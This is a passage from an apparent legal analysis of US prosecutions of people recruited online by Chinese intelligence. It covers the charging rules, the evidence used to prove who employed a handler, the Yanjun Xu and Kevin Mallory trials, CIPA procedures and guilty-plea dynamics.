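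The bribery charge also produced a conviction quickly. Zhao pleaded guilty two months after his arrest, while Wei's case took two years to reach a verdict. But bribery would not work against most people whom fake consultants approach, because a retired analyst or a software engineer at a private company usually has no official duty to violate for money.

### Who approves the charges

US attorneys, who run the Justice Department's regional offices, cannot make most of these decisions alone. The National Security Division in Washington must approve any prosecution under the Espionage Act, Section 951, Section 1831 or the main export-control laws. Local prosecutors must also consult the division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section before an arrest, search warrant, indictment, dismissal of a count or plea agreement.

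Prosecutors must involve the Justice Department's National Security Division even when they choose a fallback charge. Bribery is not on the Justice Manual's list of national security offenses, but the consultation rule covers any case that affects national security. The division also supervises false-statement and conspiracy charges that arise from such cases. It can therefore compare cases from different offices, although the treatment of Wei and Zhao suggests that it does not require identical charges.

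The Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy with regard to bringing charges under the Economic Espionage Act* requires prosecutors to get personal approval from the Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General, or the head of the National Security Division or Criminal Division before charging economic espionage under Section 1831. The rule goes back to Attorney General Janet Reno's promise to Congress, made before the act passed in 1996, that senior officials would approve every prosecution under it for five years, including those for ordinary trade secret theft. When that period ended in 2001, the Justice Department renewed the requirement only for Section 1831.

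For Section 1832, the Justice Department's *Economic Espionage*, another chapter of the Justice Manual, only urges prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime specialists. It lists the same factors for prosecutors to weigh under both sections, including any evidence of foreign involvement, the harm to the owner, whether a civil lawsuit would be an adequate remedy, and the deterrent value of a prosecution. A prosecutor with a strong theft case and thin evidence of foreign benefit therefore has a practical as well as a legal reason to start with Section 1832.

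### The February 2025 memorandum

Bondi's memorandum also limited criminal charges under the foreign-agent laws, Section 951 and FARA, to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She directed the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance instead. She also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, saying this would free resources and end risks of "weaponization" and abuse of prosecutors' discretion.

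The memorandum does not define "traditional espionage". In *Early Prosecutions Offer Glimpse Into Trump Administration's National Security Enforcement Focus*, the law firm Saul Ewing predicted that prosecutors would concentrate on espionage-like work for adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran. Online recruitment cases fit that description well. In mid-2025 prosecutors charged Yuance Chen and Liren Lai under Section 951, and the Justice Department said their arrests had disrupted a secret MSS network. The later cases against Pauken and Jin also involve alleged attempts to collect information for Chinese intelligence.

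The charge against Eileen Wang, the former California mayor, is much harder to reconcile with the memorandum. Prosecutors filed it in May 2026, 15 months after Bondi's instructions, so it was not left over from an earlier policy. According to the Justice Department's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent*, Chinese officials sent her articles to post on a supposed news website, and she once edited one at an official's request and reported how many people had viewed it. She was also in touch with John Chen, whom the department calls a high-level member of China's intelligence apparatus. She worked in secret at officials' direction, but most people would not call publishing propaganda espionage.

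Prosecutors also continued some older cases. Lu was arrested almost two years before the memorandum and still stood trial in 2026. Yaoning Sun, who ran the website with Wang, pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received four years, twice Pauken's sentence. The memorandum does not expressly require prosecutors to drop pending charges, so these cases are weaker evidence than Wang's that the department reads it loosely.

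The policy on influence cases may also have shifted. FARA.us (2025), a website about the registration law, reported in September that a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism had at least partly revived FARA enforcement, although Bondi's instructions remained in place. The memorandum directed investigators to look at FARA violations by groups that support domestic terrorism. It has little to do with false consultancies and does not explain a Section 951 charge over Chinese propaganda.

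A defendant could not have used the February memorandum to get a charge dismissed, because by its terms it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Prosecutors can also depart from its general charging rule if a supervisor approves and they record the reasons. The memorandum therefore offers very little protection to someone who knowingly collects private information for a Chinese handler. It matters more to a consultant whose work for a foreign government is open or mainly political, because prosecutors may decide not to bring a charge that the statute would allow.

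### Stacking charges

Prosecutors often bring several charges over the same relationship. The best argument for doing so is that each law requires different proof, so a weakness in one charge need not affect the others. Rogers, Ding and Lu would all have been better off if prosecutors had relied only on the charge that failed. Multiple charges can also describe the conduct more accurately. For example, selling a restricted manual and then lying to the FBI about it are separate wrongs.

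The main objection to stacking charges is that it pressures defendants to give up a trial. A defendant who thinks he can beat an espionage charge may still plead guilty if he also faces several 20-year export counts. Bondi's memorandum forbids prosecutors from using charges as leverage for a plea, but a charge they bring for legitimate reasons creates the same pressure. Jurors may also assume that a long indictment must contain some truth, or settle a disagreement by convicting on the lesser counts.

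Split verdicts like Wei's and Lu's suggest that jurors can judge each charge separately. But such verdicts cover only defendants who went to trial, so they do not resolve the objection about guilty pleas.

The objection to extra counts is strongest when they mostly repeat the same accusation. In Ding's case, charging theft as well as economic espionage meant prosecutors could still win a conviction if they failed to prove foreign benefit, but dividing the files into seven categories gave no such protection. A single bribery or false-statement count is easier to justify if it covers conduct that the main charge might miss.

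## Proving that an intelligence service was behind the contact

When a contact used a cover identity, prosecutors usually have to prove both who the contact worked for and what the defendant knew about it. Proving one does not prove the other. An engineer may write reports for an intelligence officer for a year and suspect nothing, and another may feel sure he is selling secrets to China when his buyer is an undercover FBI agent.

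The charge determines how much it matters whom the contact really worked for and whom the defendant believed he worked for. Section 951 requires proof of both. Under Section 794, which covers delivery of defense information to any Chinese citizen, the contact's real job matters mainly as evidence of what the defendant had reason to believe. Someone who stole trade secrets could be guilty of economic espionage even if the contact he believed was a government agent was a private businessman.

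### What each kind of evidence proves

The best proof that a handler works for an intelligence service usually comes from his own accounts and devices. Even if he never leaves China, he may keep his email with an American company, which must comply with a US search warrant. While investigating Yanjun Xu, the MSS officer who had paid Ji Chaoqun, agents obtained warrants for two Gmail addresses. Each was also the Apple ID for an iPhone that backed up its data to iCloud, according to a New York Times account quoted in Slashdot's *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China's Campaign To Steal American Secrets*. Agents then obtained the backups with warrants for the iCloud accounts. ThePrint, citing Bloomberg, reports that the backups contained an official Chinese form that helped the FBI confirm Xu worked for the MSS. But a handler's personnel records do not prove what a target knew unless the target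 saw them or learned their contents.

Written tasks can help prove both that an intelligence service was behind the contact and that the target knew it. Intelligence services give their officers "requirements", lists of information that specialists at home want, and an officer may pass these on almost unchanged. A target who receives such a list knows what the client wants. A think tank might want an essay on trade policy but has less use for the dimensions of a jet engine's fan blade. A rival manufacturer would also want those dimensions, however, so a technical request is better evidence that the client wanted secrets than that the client was a government.

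Payments show that the relationship was real, but they rarely identify the employer unless investigators can trace the money to a state body. The amount may look ordinary. Kevin Mallory, the former CIA officer, told the FBI that his Chinese contacts paid his daily consulting rate plus some expenses. How he wanted to receive later payments was more revealing. According to Green's FBI affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (2017), Mallory told his contact that he had arranged a dollar account in another name, and proposed four equal transfers on four consecutive days.

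A specially prepared phone is strong evidence that the defendant knew an intelligence service was behind the contact. Consultants often use encrypted apps, but few clients give them a phone customized to send secret messages to one matching handset and train them to use it. The phone is also some evidence of who the contact worked for, since an ordinary consultancy would have little reason to produce one.

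Concealment is easier to misread. An employee who hides a consulting job may only fear that his company will forbid it, and someone who hides cash from customs may be worried about tax. Concealment is stronger evidence when the defendant follows a handler's security instructions or lies specifically about the contact.

Expert witnesses, usually retired intelligence officers, can explain why a series of ordinary-looking events resembles a recruitment. Their testimony can help show who the contact worked for and what the contact wanted, but the rules of evidence forbid them to tell the jury what the defendant was thinking.

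In an undercover recording, the supposed foreign officer is an FBI agent, so the recording cannot prove a link to a foreign service unless the defendant talks about earlier dealings. But it can show what the defendant believed. A defendant who offers to help a man he believes to be an MSS officer, as Ji did, can hardly claim that he thought he was working for a private consultancy. He can still argue entrapment, meaning that the government induced him to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit.

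The defendant's own admissions are the most direct evidence of knowledge, but how well they prove who employed the contact depends on how the defendant knew. Pauken said that his handler's MSS connection was "obvious", but he had dealt with her for years. A recruit who had exchanged three emails would only have been guessing. Federal courts also require some independent evidence to support a confession made after the crime, so prosecutors cannot rest the whole case on one interview.

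### Using an absent handler's messages

Jurors in these trials read long exchanges between handler and target, even though a handler in China will not come to an American court to answer questions. The hearsay rule normally keeps out such out-of-court statements if a party offers them to prove what they assert.

Much of what a handler writes is not hearsay, because prosecutors don't offer it to prove that what he wrote is true. "Bring your work computer" is an instruction, which can't be true or false, and prosecutors offer it to show what the target was told to do. When a handler writes that he works for a think tank, prosecutors offer the message to show that he lied. A separate rule lets prosecutors use the target's own messages against him if he is the defendant.

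Prosecutors use the co-conspirator rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(E), to introduce the handler's factual statements, such as a message that his boss has approved a payment. The judge must find it more likely than not that a conspiracy existed, that the handler and the defendant both belonged to it, and that the handler made the statement during the conspiracy and to advance it. The judge can consider the statement itself, but it cannot be the only proof of the conspiracy. Prosecutors can use the rule even if they have not charged conspiracy.

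The rule that admits co-conspirators' statements is harder to apply to the early months of an online recruitment, when the target may be writing honest essays and has not agreed to do anything unlawful. If the handler was already conspiring with his superiors, courts generally allow his earlier statements against a target who joined later. Without evidence of that earlier conspiracy, prosecutors need another legal ground for showing the statements to the jury. An undercover agent's statements never qualify under the rule, because the agent is only pretending to conspire. Jurors hear them as context for the defendant's replies.

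Judges often deal with these questions before trial. In *United States v. Chen* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), a trade-secret case, prosecutors gave notice of the co-conspirator statements they meant to use and outlined the supporting evidence. An early ruling may not be final. In *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2021), the judge said he would still hear objections to individual statements as they arose at trial.

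The defendants in that Idaho case also relied on the Constitution's Confrontation Clause, which gives the accused the right to face the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court has limited this right to "testimonial" statements, such as an arrested accomplice's account to the police. A handler's message to a fellow plotter arranging a delivery is not normally testimonial, so a defendant usually cannot exclude it just because he has no chance to cross-examine the handler.

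Prosecutors must also authenticate the messages by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that they are what prosecutors claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Motions in Limine* (2023), from a fraud case, makes separate requests to find recorded calls and phone material properly authenticated and to admit the statements of defendants and co-conspirators. An examiner can testify about extracting messages from a phone. For records held by an internet or phone company, the company's written certificate can replace a live witness. The other side must receive reasonable written notice and a fair opportunity to challenge the records, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Second Order on Pretrial Motions*.

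A certificate from Google proves that an account sent a message, but several people may have used the account. Prosecutors therefore look for details that connect the account to one person, such as family photographs, travel bookings or a meeting that the person attended as arranged.

The same rules can help a target. If a handler repeatedly wrote that his clients were private investors, the defense can offer those messages to show why the target believed him, whether or not the claim was true.

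### Yanjun Xu's trial

Xu is unusual because he was a handler who stood trial. He knew who employed him, so the dispute over his state of mind was about what he wanted from the engineers he met.

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in the Jiangsu provincial department's Sixth Bureau, which collects scientific and technical intelligence. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, later reviewed the evidence. *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024) reports that the MSS officers invited foreign aviation experts to lecture in China between 2013 and 2018. The officers paid the experts' travel costs and an additional sum afterwards. Xu often called himself Qu Hui and claimed to be a director of a provincial science association. He worked with experts from state-owned aviation companies and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. These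 experts met Xu before a visit to learn what technology he wanted. They then talked to the guest and helped decide what the information was worth and what to ask next.

Xu's targets included employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran. According to WCPO's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021), former Honeywell engineer Arthur Gau testified that Xu had paid for his flight and given him $5,000 in cash for a university presentation on auxiliary power units. Jurors could compare his account with what happened at GE.

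In March 2017, a man calling himself Chen Feng messaged David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialized in composite fan blades, on LinkedIn. (Xiaoqing Zheng, the turbine engineer, is a different person.) Chen claimed to head the Nanjing university's international exchange office and invited Zheng to lecture. Zheng accepted, but warned that an agreement prevented him from discussing his work or sharing GE's proprietary information. He did not tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he copied five export-controlled GE training files onto his personal computer without permission. In China, Chen introduced him to "Qu Hui" and gave him $3,500, which Zheng understood had come from Xu.

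FBI agents interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. Under the FBI's direction, he told Chen and Xu that he was interested in another exchange. Xu sent him a list of "domestic requirements" and asked for a directory of the files on his computer. He also warned Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email.

Zheng then said that GE needed him in Europe that spring, so he could not visit China. Xu agreed to meet him there and asked him to bring his work computer and a portable drive with the files copied onto it. When Zheng insisted on Belgium, Xu suggested a coffee shop so that other GE employees would not see them. The change of location gave the FBI a chance to have Xu arrested in a country that could extradite him.

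On April 1, 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague, Xu Heng, at a mall in Brussels. The two men had an empty hard drive, many blank memory cards and a card reader. They also had $7,000 and more than 7,700 euros in brown envelopes, according to WCPO's *FBI testifies to cryptic text messages, envelopes of cash* (2021). The police seized four phones. The next day, someone remotely wiped one that investigators tied to Xu Heng. Another phone contained vacation photographs of Zheng's family and a note about the size and materials of a fan blade.

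FBI agent Todd Vokas read some of the recovered messages to the jury. In one, an unidentified sender said he had left a USB drive with encrypted documents in an eyeglass box in a bookcase. Agents also used records from Google and Apple to show who owned the phones. Xu's lawyer, Ralph Kohnen, called his client the victim of an FBI setup and a pawn in a trade war.

Xu argued that he lacked the required intent because he had wanted only publicly available information. Davis thought that, if this were true, he would not have needed the false name, the European cover job or the precautions against GE finding out. That goes a little too far, since an intelligence officer might use a false name even when collecting newspapers. Xu's requests for the file directory and the work computer are much better evidence, because he would have needed neither to discuss published research. His blank drives suggest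 that he intended to copy what Zheng brought.

In November 2021 the jury convicted Xu on all four counts: conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage, and conspiracy and attempt to steal trade secrets. The attempt counts concerned only GE, while the conspiracy counts covered the period from 2013. Xu argued on appeal that each conspiracy count combined several unrelated schemes, so some jurors might have relied on the hacking of Safran and others on the approach to GE. The Sixth Circuit replied that prosecutors had alleged one continuing agreement with his associates to steal aviation secrets. As in Ji's case, jurors did not need to agree on which steps he took, only that the agreement existed and that he had joined it.

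The ruling allowed prosecutors to use the earlier lectures as part of the conspiracy, which made it harder for Xu to present the GE approach as an isolated academic exchange. Xu's plotting with other MSS officers also helped the prosecutors, because Zheng was helping the FBI by the time Xu asked for the computer.

Xu was sentenced to 20 years in prison and argued that other trade-secret thieves had received shorter sentences. Davis answered that they were company insiders, while Xu was an international spy who had repeatedly targeted foreign companies. Proof of his job therefore affected his sentence as well as the verdict. The court affirmed his conviction and sentence on August 30, 2024.

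### The challenge to expert testimony

At Xu's trial, prosecutors called James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, to explain the MSS's methods. He described a "recruitment cycle" that he said all intelligence services use, and told jurors how Xu's dealings with Zheng fit it. In his opinion, the request for the work computer showed that the relationship was moving into the "producing stage", when a source starts to provide information.

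Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b) bars an expert in a criminal case from giving an opinion about whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime. Xu's lawyers pointed out that Olson had talked about what Xu was thinking and wanted. They objected most strongly to his statement that he had "no question" that Xu's conversations and actions were "those of an intelligence officer conducting espionage".

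The Sixth Circuit distinguished between describing how people commonly carry out a crime and testifying that the defendant intended to commit it. For example, police experts may tell jurors that a quantity of drugs is consistent with dealing. Reading the testimony as a whole, the court concluded that Olson had compared Xu's actions with known espionage techniques and left the jury to decide whether Xu intended to steal trade secrets. Two months earlier, in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court had also read the rule narrowly, allowing an expert to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying.

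Xu objected under Rule 704(b) only once during Olson's testimony, and moved to strike other parts of it three days after it ended. The trial judge, Timothy Black, refused to strike them but told the jurors to disregard any testimony by Olson that Xu intended to steal trade secrets, without specifying which passages he meant. The appeals court thought this instruction would have cured any error.

The court was generous to prosecutors. An expert who says he has no doubt that the defendant was "conducting espionage" comes very close to stating what the defendant intended, and jurors may struggle to forget it. The ruling did limited harm in Xu's case because his own requests to Zheng were so incriminating. The same testimony would be much more dangerous in a case that rested mainly on an expert's reading of ambiguous emails.

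A defense lawyer can also attack the expert's comparison. Universities invite engineers to lecture, pay their fares and ask follow-up questions, so these facts are "consistent with" both espionage and ordinary academic life. An expert's testimony is more useful when he can identify something a university would have no reason to do. On cross-examination, the lawyer can ask how often the expert has seen the same pattern in an innocent exchange, and whether he has any direct experience of the foreign service.

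### Kevin Mallory's trial

Much of the evidence about Mallory's contacts came from Mallory himself. In *United States v. Mallory* (2018), Judge T.S. Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia drew on recorded CIA and FBI interviews with Mallory, data from the phone his contact had supplied, and expert testimony. The opinion describes the contact, Michael Yang, as a Chinese citizen whom Mallory "believed" to be an intelligence officer. Under Section 794, prosecutors did not have to prove that his belief was correct.

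There was some independent reason to suspect Yang's cover. According to Green, the FBI had assessed since at least 2014 that the Shanghai branch of the MSS used employees of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences to find and evaluate possible sources, and that the branch's officers pretended to work there. But this assessment appeared in an affidavit supporting an arrest, and the academy is a real and well-known research institution, so affiliation with it could not by itself prove that Yang was a spy.

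A recruiter named Richard Yang first approached Mallory on LinkedIn in February 2017 and introduced him to Michael. Mallory was struggling financially and had missed at least two mortgage payments. His notes of a video call with Michael listed an American missile-defense system, the South China Sea, Chinese currency manipulation and public-private partnerships. A genuine think tank could ask about all four topics, although the missile system was a sensitive subject to raise with a former intelligence officer.

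Before his first trip, in March, Mallory asked Yang to leave him a phone in a sealed envelope, initialed and taped, inside another envelope, so he could tell if anyone had tampered with it. After arriving in Shanghai, he emailed Yang nine unclassified pages as "examples", including a list of military intelligence acronyms. A former head of operations at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said sending them was consistent with a possible source showing a suspected intelligence officer what he had access to, according to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory* (FindLaw).

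Mallory spent several hours in meetings with Yang and Yang's supposed boss, "Mr. Ding". He later told investigators that he realized during these meetings that both men were intelligence officers seeking US government secrets. The timing was important because, by his own account, he already knew this when he sent them classified documents almost two months later.

On a second trip, in April, Yang gave Mallory a customized Samsung phone and trained him to use it. Mallory called it a "covert communications" device. On the way home, he told customs officers in Chicago that he had bought the phone for his wife. They also found $16,500 in cash, although he had declared that he was carrying no more than $10,000.

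Four days later, Mallory took nine documents to a FedEx store near his home in Leesburg, Virginia. A clerk scanned the 47 pages onto a memory card and shredded the originals. The store's cameras recorded the visit, and agents later found matching pages on two memory cards in his house. Around midnight on May 1, he used the Samsung to send Yang a handwritten table of contents and a "White Paper" about a proposed DIA operation against China. It contained information about two people who had secretly worked for the DIA and whom Mallory had once handled. Yang confirmed receiving the files and asked for more.

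Mallory's messages to Yang left little doubt about what he was selling. He said he had blacked out the top-secret marking on a document, and later said that Yang's aim was to get information and his own was to get paid.

Meanwhile, Mallory was trying to report the same people to the CIA. Before the first trip, he had asked a church acquaintance who worked there to put him in touch with someone handling China. The acquaintance became uncomfortable and told CIA security. After the customs search, Mallory tried again, and in May he met a CIA investigator and then the FBI.

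At the FBI meeting on May 24, Mallory said he believed the men worked for Chinese intelligence because their methods and assignments did not fit a legitimate company, which his own training made easy to spot. They had also encouraged him to get a government job. He admitted writing two short, unclassified policy papers for them but denied sending anything else except a test message on the phone.

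Mallory then demonstrated the phone, which he thought deleted its message history. Several secure messages appeared on the screen, including one in which he promised to bring "the remainder of the documents". An agent testified that Mallory looked "very visibly surprised". Mallory said he had been stringing Yang along and had nothing to give him, but he let the FBI copy the phone. By early June technicians had recovered more of the conversation, and the copy also contained classified documents.

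Mallory's account of the contacts in the interview proved that he knew who they were, and his denial became the basis of a false-statement count. Courthouse News' *Judge Tosses Two Charges Against Convicted Spy* reports that jurors watched video of him talking voluntarily to the FBI. An innocent man who suspected a foreign approach might also have gone to the CIA, but he would have had no reason to hide the documents he had sent.

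### The two counts Mallory's judge set aside

The jury convicted Mallory in June 2018 on all four counts. The following month, Ellis threw out the delivery and attempt counts because prosecutors had not proved where Mallory was when he sent the documents.

Prosecutors had to show only that the crime more likely than not took place in the district where they brought the case, a requirement called venue. They argued that Mallory kept the phone at home, that the transmission took place around midnight, and that he had shoulder surgery that week and probably could not drive far. Ellis wrote in *Memorandum Opinion* that the phone was mobile and Mallory's home was close to several other court districts. He reasoned that the crime of delivery took place where Mallory "pressed send", and that no evidence showed where that was. He noted that prosecutors had offered no cell-tower records and had never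 asked for the jury to decide venue.

Prosecutors also argued that the attempt began when Mallory scanned the documents at the FedEx store, which was in the right district. An attempt requires a substantial step that strongly confirms the defendant's criminal purpose. Ellis thought the scanning was too ambiguous, since Mallory waited about a week before sending anything and contacted the CIA in the meantime. Mallory might still have been deciding whether to sell the documents or offer himself to the CIA as a double agent.

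That reasoning supports Mallory's double-agent theory more than the verdict might suggest, but only about his intent on the day of the scan. By May 5 he had sent documents, asked for money and completed the steps to send more. His conspiracy conviction survived, and he received 20 years for it.

On appeal, Mallory argued that the instructions had allowed the jury to convict him for carelessness. The judge had told jurors that Mallory had "reason to believe" the information would help a foreign nation if he knew facts from which he concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that it would. The Fourth Circuit upheld the instruction in July 2022, noting that the judge had expressly ruled out negligence and had also required the jury to find that Mallory acted willfully, with a bad purpose to disobey or disregard the law.

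Under the instruction, jurors had to decide what a reasonable person "in defendant's position" would have concluded. This standard worked against Mallory, who had spent years recruiting and running sources, but it would be fairer to a graduate student who received the same LinkedIn message and had never heard of the MSS.

Mallory also argued that he and Yang had not conspired because they were only a seller and a buyer. In drug cases, a single sale does not prove a conspiracy, because every sale requires two people to agree. The court replied that Yang was not buying secrets for his own "consumption and pleasure". It said he and Mallory had worked together, using repeated trips and a special phone, to get the information to others in China, including Yang's boss.

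Finally, Mallory challenged the use of the silent witness rule, which lets lawyers show jurors secret documents without reading them aloud. Ellis had applied it even to 17 public documents that Mallory's lawyers used to argue that the White Paper revealed nothing new. He did so because spectators might have worked out the classified contents from those documents. The Fourth Circuit upheld this too. The jurors could still read every document, and the restriction covered only about half an hour of the trial.

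### Signs of a weak case

Mallory's training, the supplied phone and his own admissions made up for the limited evidence about Yang. Prosecutors will have more trouble where any of the following is true:

- Only private businesses received the information or were meant to. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. Prosecutors then need evidence that the state sponsored or controlled the business, or that the defendant had some other benefit to the state in mind.
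- The evidence of the defendant's interest in working with the state dates from after the act, as in Linwei Ding's case.
- Nobody assigned the defendant any work. This is usually fatal under Section 951 unless other evidence shows an agreement to act under foreign direction, but it is less serious under Section 1831 or Section 794.
- The target may have believed the cover story. John Rogers's hotel-room meetings were supposedly "classes", and David Zheng had received what looked like a university invitation. Prosecutors should look for the point at which the requests, payments or secrecy stopped making sense for the supposed client, and for evidence that the target noticed.

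## Why most defendants plead guilty

Federal defendants of every kind usually plead guilty. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, 97.7 percent did so in fiscal year 2025. In espionage cases, secret evidence and long maximum sentences give both sides extra reasons to agree to a plea. Even so, the best-known espionage cases go to trial surprisingly often.

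### Counting pleas and trials

| China-related cases | Pleaded guilty | Went to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with actual or suspected intelligence recruiters | Shriver, Hansen, Yeo, Zhao, Schultz, Pauken | Mallory, Xu, Ji, Wei, Rogers |
| Other agent and trade-secret cases | Tang, Sun, Eileen Wang, Gong, Lu's co-defendant | Liew, Xiaoqing Zheng, Ji Wang, Ding, Lu |

That makes 11 guilty pleas and ten trials. If Liren Lai and Yuance Chen also pleaded guilty, there would be 13 pleas. Pleas are probably still more common than this count suggests, because a trial produces testimony and appeals court opinions that keep a case in public view for years, while a plea may produce little more than a press release.

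Official statistics do not show how often espionage defendants plead guilty. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's "National Defense" category, 491 of 499 cases ended in guilty pleas in 2025. But there are far fewer than 499 spy cases a year, so most of these cases must involve other offenses, probably export violations.

Trials have been fairly frequent lately. Juries reached verdicts on Wei and Ji Wang in 2025 and on Ding, Rogers and Lu in 2026, and the Justice Department abandoned a sixth trial, of the Pangang companies, after less than a week. All five individuals were found guilty of at least one charge, but Rogers and Ding escaped the economic espionage charges. A defendant with a real argument about foreign benefit therefore has some reason to go to trial.

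### How CIPA works

A defendant who knows secrets can threaten to reveal them at trial, hoping the government will drop the case to keep them secret. Lawyers call this graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 to let judges deal with such threats before trial. Some defendants, though, request secret evidence because they need it to show what they knew or intended.

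The process begins when prosecutors share evidence with the defense. The judge issues an order restricting who may see classified material, and defense lawyers generally need security clearances, though judges and jurors do not. Prosecutors must hand over classified information that is relevant and helpful to the defense, but they can ask the judge, without the defense present, to let them delete passages or provide a summary instead. *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for federal judges (Reagan, 2013), quotes an appeals court that compared itself to "standby counsel" for the defendants when reviewing decisions on such requests, because it had to guess what would help lawyers who could not see the file.

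The defendant must then give written notice of any classified information he expects to disclose, including in testimony. Notice is due 30 days before trial unless the judge sets another deadline. The judge can exclude anything the notice leaves out.

Kevin Mallory, the former CIA officer, filed three notices. He planned to argue that he had sent his Chinese contact worthless material and withheld secrets that a real spy would have sold. He also planned to argue that he was using his training to identify foreign officers. His evidence included transcripts of his CIA and FBI interviews, his CIA career profile, and a copy he had kept of the last cable from the US embassy in Tehran after the 1979 revolution.

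Prosecutors can respond by asking for a hearing on whether each item is relevant and admissible. If the Attorney General certifies that an open hearing might reveal secrets, the judge must hold it in private. Some courts apply the ordinary rules of evidence. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, also weighs the public interest in secrecy, but it allows disclosure if the information is helpful to the defense or essential to a fair decision.

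Judge Ellis held three hearings in Mallory's case in March and April 2018. In an order published by FindLaw, he allowed Mallory to tell jurors about his counterintelligence training and the better secrets he could have sold, but not to name programs or places. Mallory could also show that he had kept the Tehran cable, as evidence that intelligence officers keep classified mementos without meaning to sell them, but he could not show the parts that were still classified.

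When a judge rules that classified information is admissible, prosecutors can propose a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". Mallory's lawyers and the prosecutors agreed on summaries of his career. Jurors learned from one summary that he had known the identities of sensitive CIA sources, which China would have valued highly, but not who those sources were.

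If the judge rejects a substitute for classified evidence, prosecutors can appeal before trial. The Attorney General can also block disclosure by filing an affidavit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), the judge must then dismiss the indictment unless that would not serve "the interests of justice". In that case, the judge can take other steps, such as dismissing particular counts or deciding a disputed issue against the government. The Justice Department's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* explains that the law is meant to let the government know in advance how much a prosecution would harm national security.

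Prosecutors have sometimes decided that a trial would reveal too much. In the case of the lobbyists Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, Judge Ellis rejected some of the redactions prosecutors proposed and ordered other substitutes. The Fourth Circuit upheld his ruling in 2009. Prosecutors dropped the case a few months later, citing the secrets a trial would reveal and the strict standard of intent Ellis had set.

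The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) has made it harder for defendants to escape prosecution by threatening to reveal classified information at trial, but a plea still spares the government months of hearings and the risk of an unfavorable ruling. This matters most when the defendant is a former intelligence officer. It does little to explain a plea by an engineer accused of copying a company's files, because those files are usually confidential but not classified.

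### The silent witness method

At trial, the jury can see a classified document without the public seeing it. In the silent witness method, the judge, the lawyers, the jurors and the witness each have a copy. The witness directs the jurors to a numbered line instead of reading it aloud, and answers questions about it without revealing what it says. Judges developed the method to supplement CIPA, which does not mention it.

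The method limits the defendant's right to a public trial, so Ellis required prosecutors to meet four conditions in both the lobbyists' case and Mallory's. They had to show an overriding reason for secrecy, restrict no more of the trial than necessary, show that no reasonable alternative existed, and leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself.

In the lobbyists' case, prosecutors wanted to use the method extensively, with witnesses referring to countries as A, B and C and to people as X, Y and Z. Ellis refused, but he approved a narrower version for Mallory's trial, covering a small set of documents and the secret parts of Mallory's chats with his contact. The public could see redacted copies.

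Ellis acknowledged that the silent witness method may suggest to jurors that a document is a closely held secret, which prosecutors have to prove. He expected the defense to answer this by questioning witnesses about similar information that was already public, but the defense had to use the method for those public documents too. Such difficulties give defendants another reason to doubt that a trial will go well.

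### Surveillance, witnesses and debriefings

Prosecutors also want to protect how they obtained their evidence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, if the Attorney General swears that disclosing a surveillance application would harm national security, the judge reviews the application in private. Defense lawyers almost never see these applications, and Wei's lawyers did not. A trial is therefore unlikely to reveal the application, but it may reveal which phones and rooms the FBI was monitoring, and China's intelligence services can read about that in the news.

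Witnesses from intelligence agencies raise a similar problem, since an officer's real name may be classified. In Mallory's case, Ellis allowed two witnesses to testify as "John Doe" and "Robert Johnson". They could testify behind a screen that hid them from the public but not from Mallory or the jury, and could wear light disguises when entering and leaving the courthouse. He refused these protections for a third witness, whose CIA job was not secret. Such protections make a trial possible, but an agency may still prefer that its officers not testify.

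A plea can also help investigators learn what the defendant knows. He may be the only person outside the foreign intelligence service who can say what he handed over, and a guilty verdict at trial does not require him to tell them.

The case of Jun Wei Yeo, the Singaporean who ran a fake consultancy, shows how useful such information can be. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, several of his Chinese contacts sometimes gave him identical assignments. He concluded that a central authority in Beijing was sending research questions to different parts of the intelligence service. His handlers told him to look for people who were unhappy at work, had money problems or had children to support. He also said that officials in China regularly took him out of the customs line to conceal his identity. Some of this would help the FBI recognize other operations, even if it added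 nothing to his sentence.

The FBI may prefer to use a suspect rather than prosecute him. The Washington Times (2026) reports that court papers suggest agents first tried to recruit Thomas Pauken, the American go-between, as a double agent. They apparently gave up after he let his Chinese contacts know he had met the FBI. His later plea agreement recorded that he had cooperated with investigators and barred him from contacting foreign intelligence officers without the FBI's permission. The newspaper took this as a sign that the FBI might still want him as a double agent, but the clause could equally be meant to keep him away from his old handlers.

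### The defendant's calculation

Defendants usually plead guilty mainly in the hope of a shorter sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the sentencing guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. The guidelines assign each offense a level, adjust it for the facts, and combine it with the defendant's criminal record to give a range in months. The judge must consider the range but does not have to follow it.

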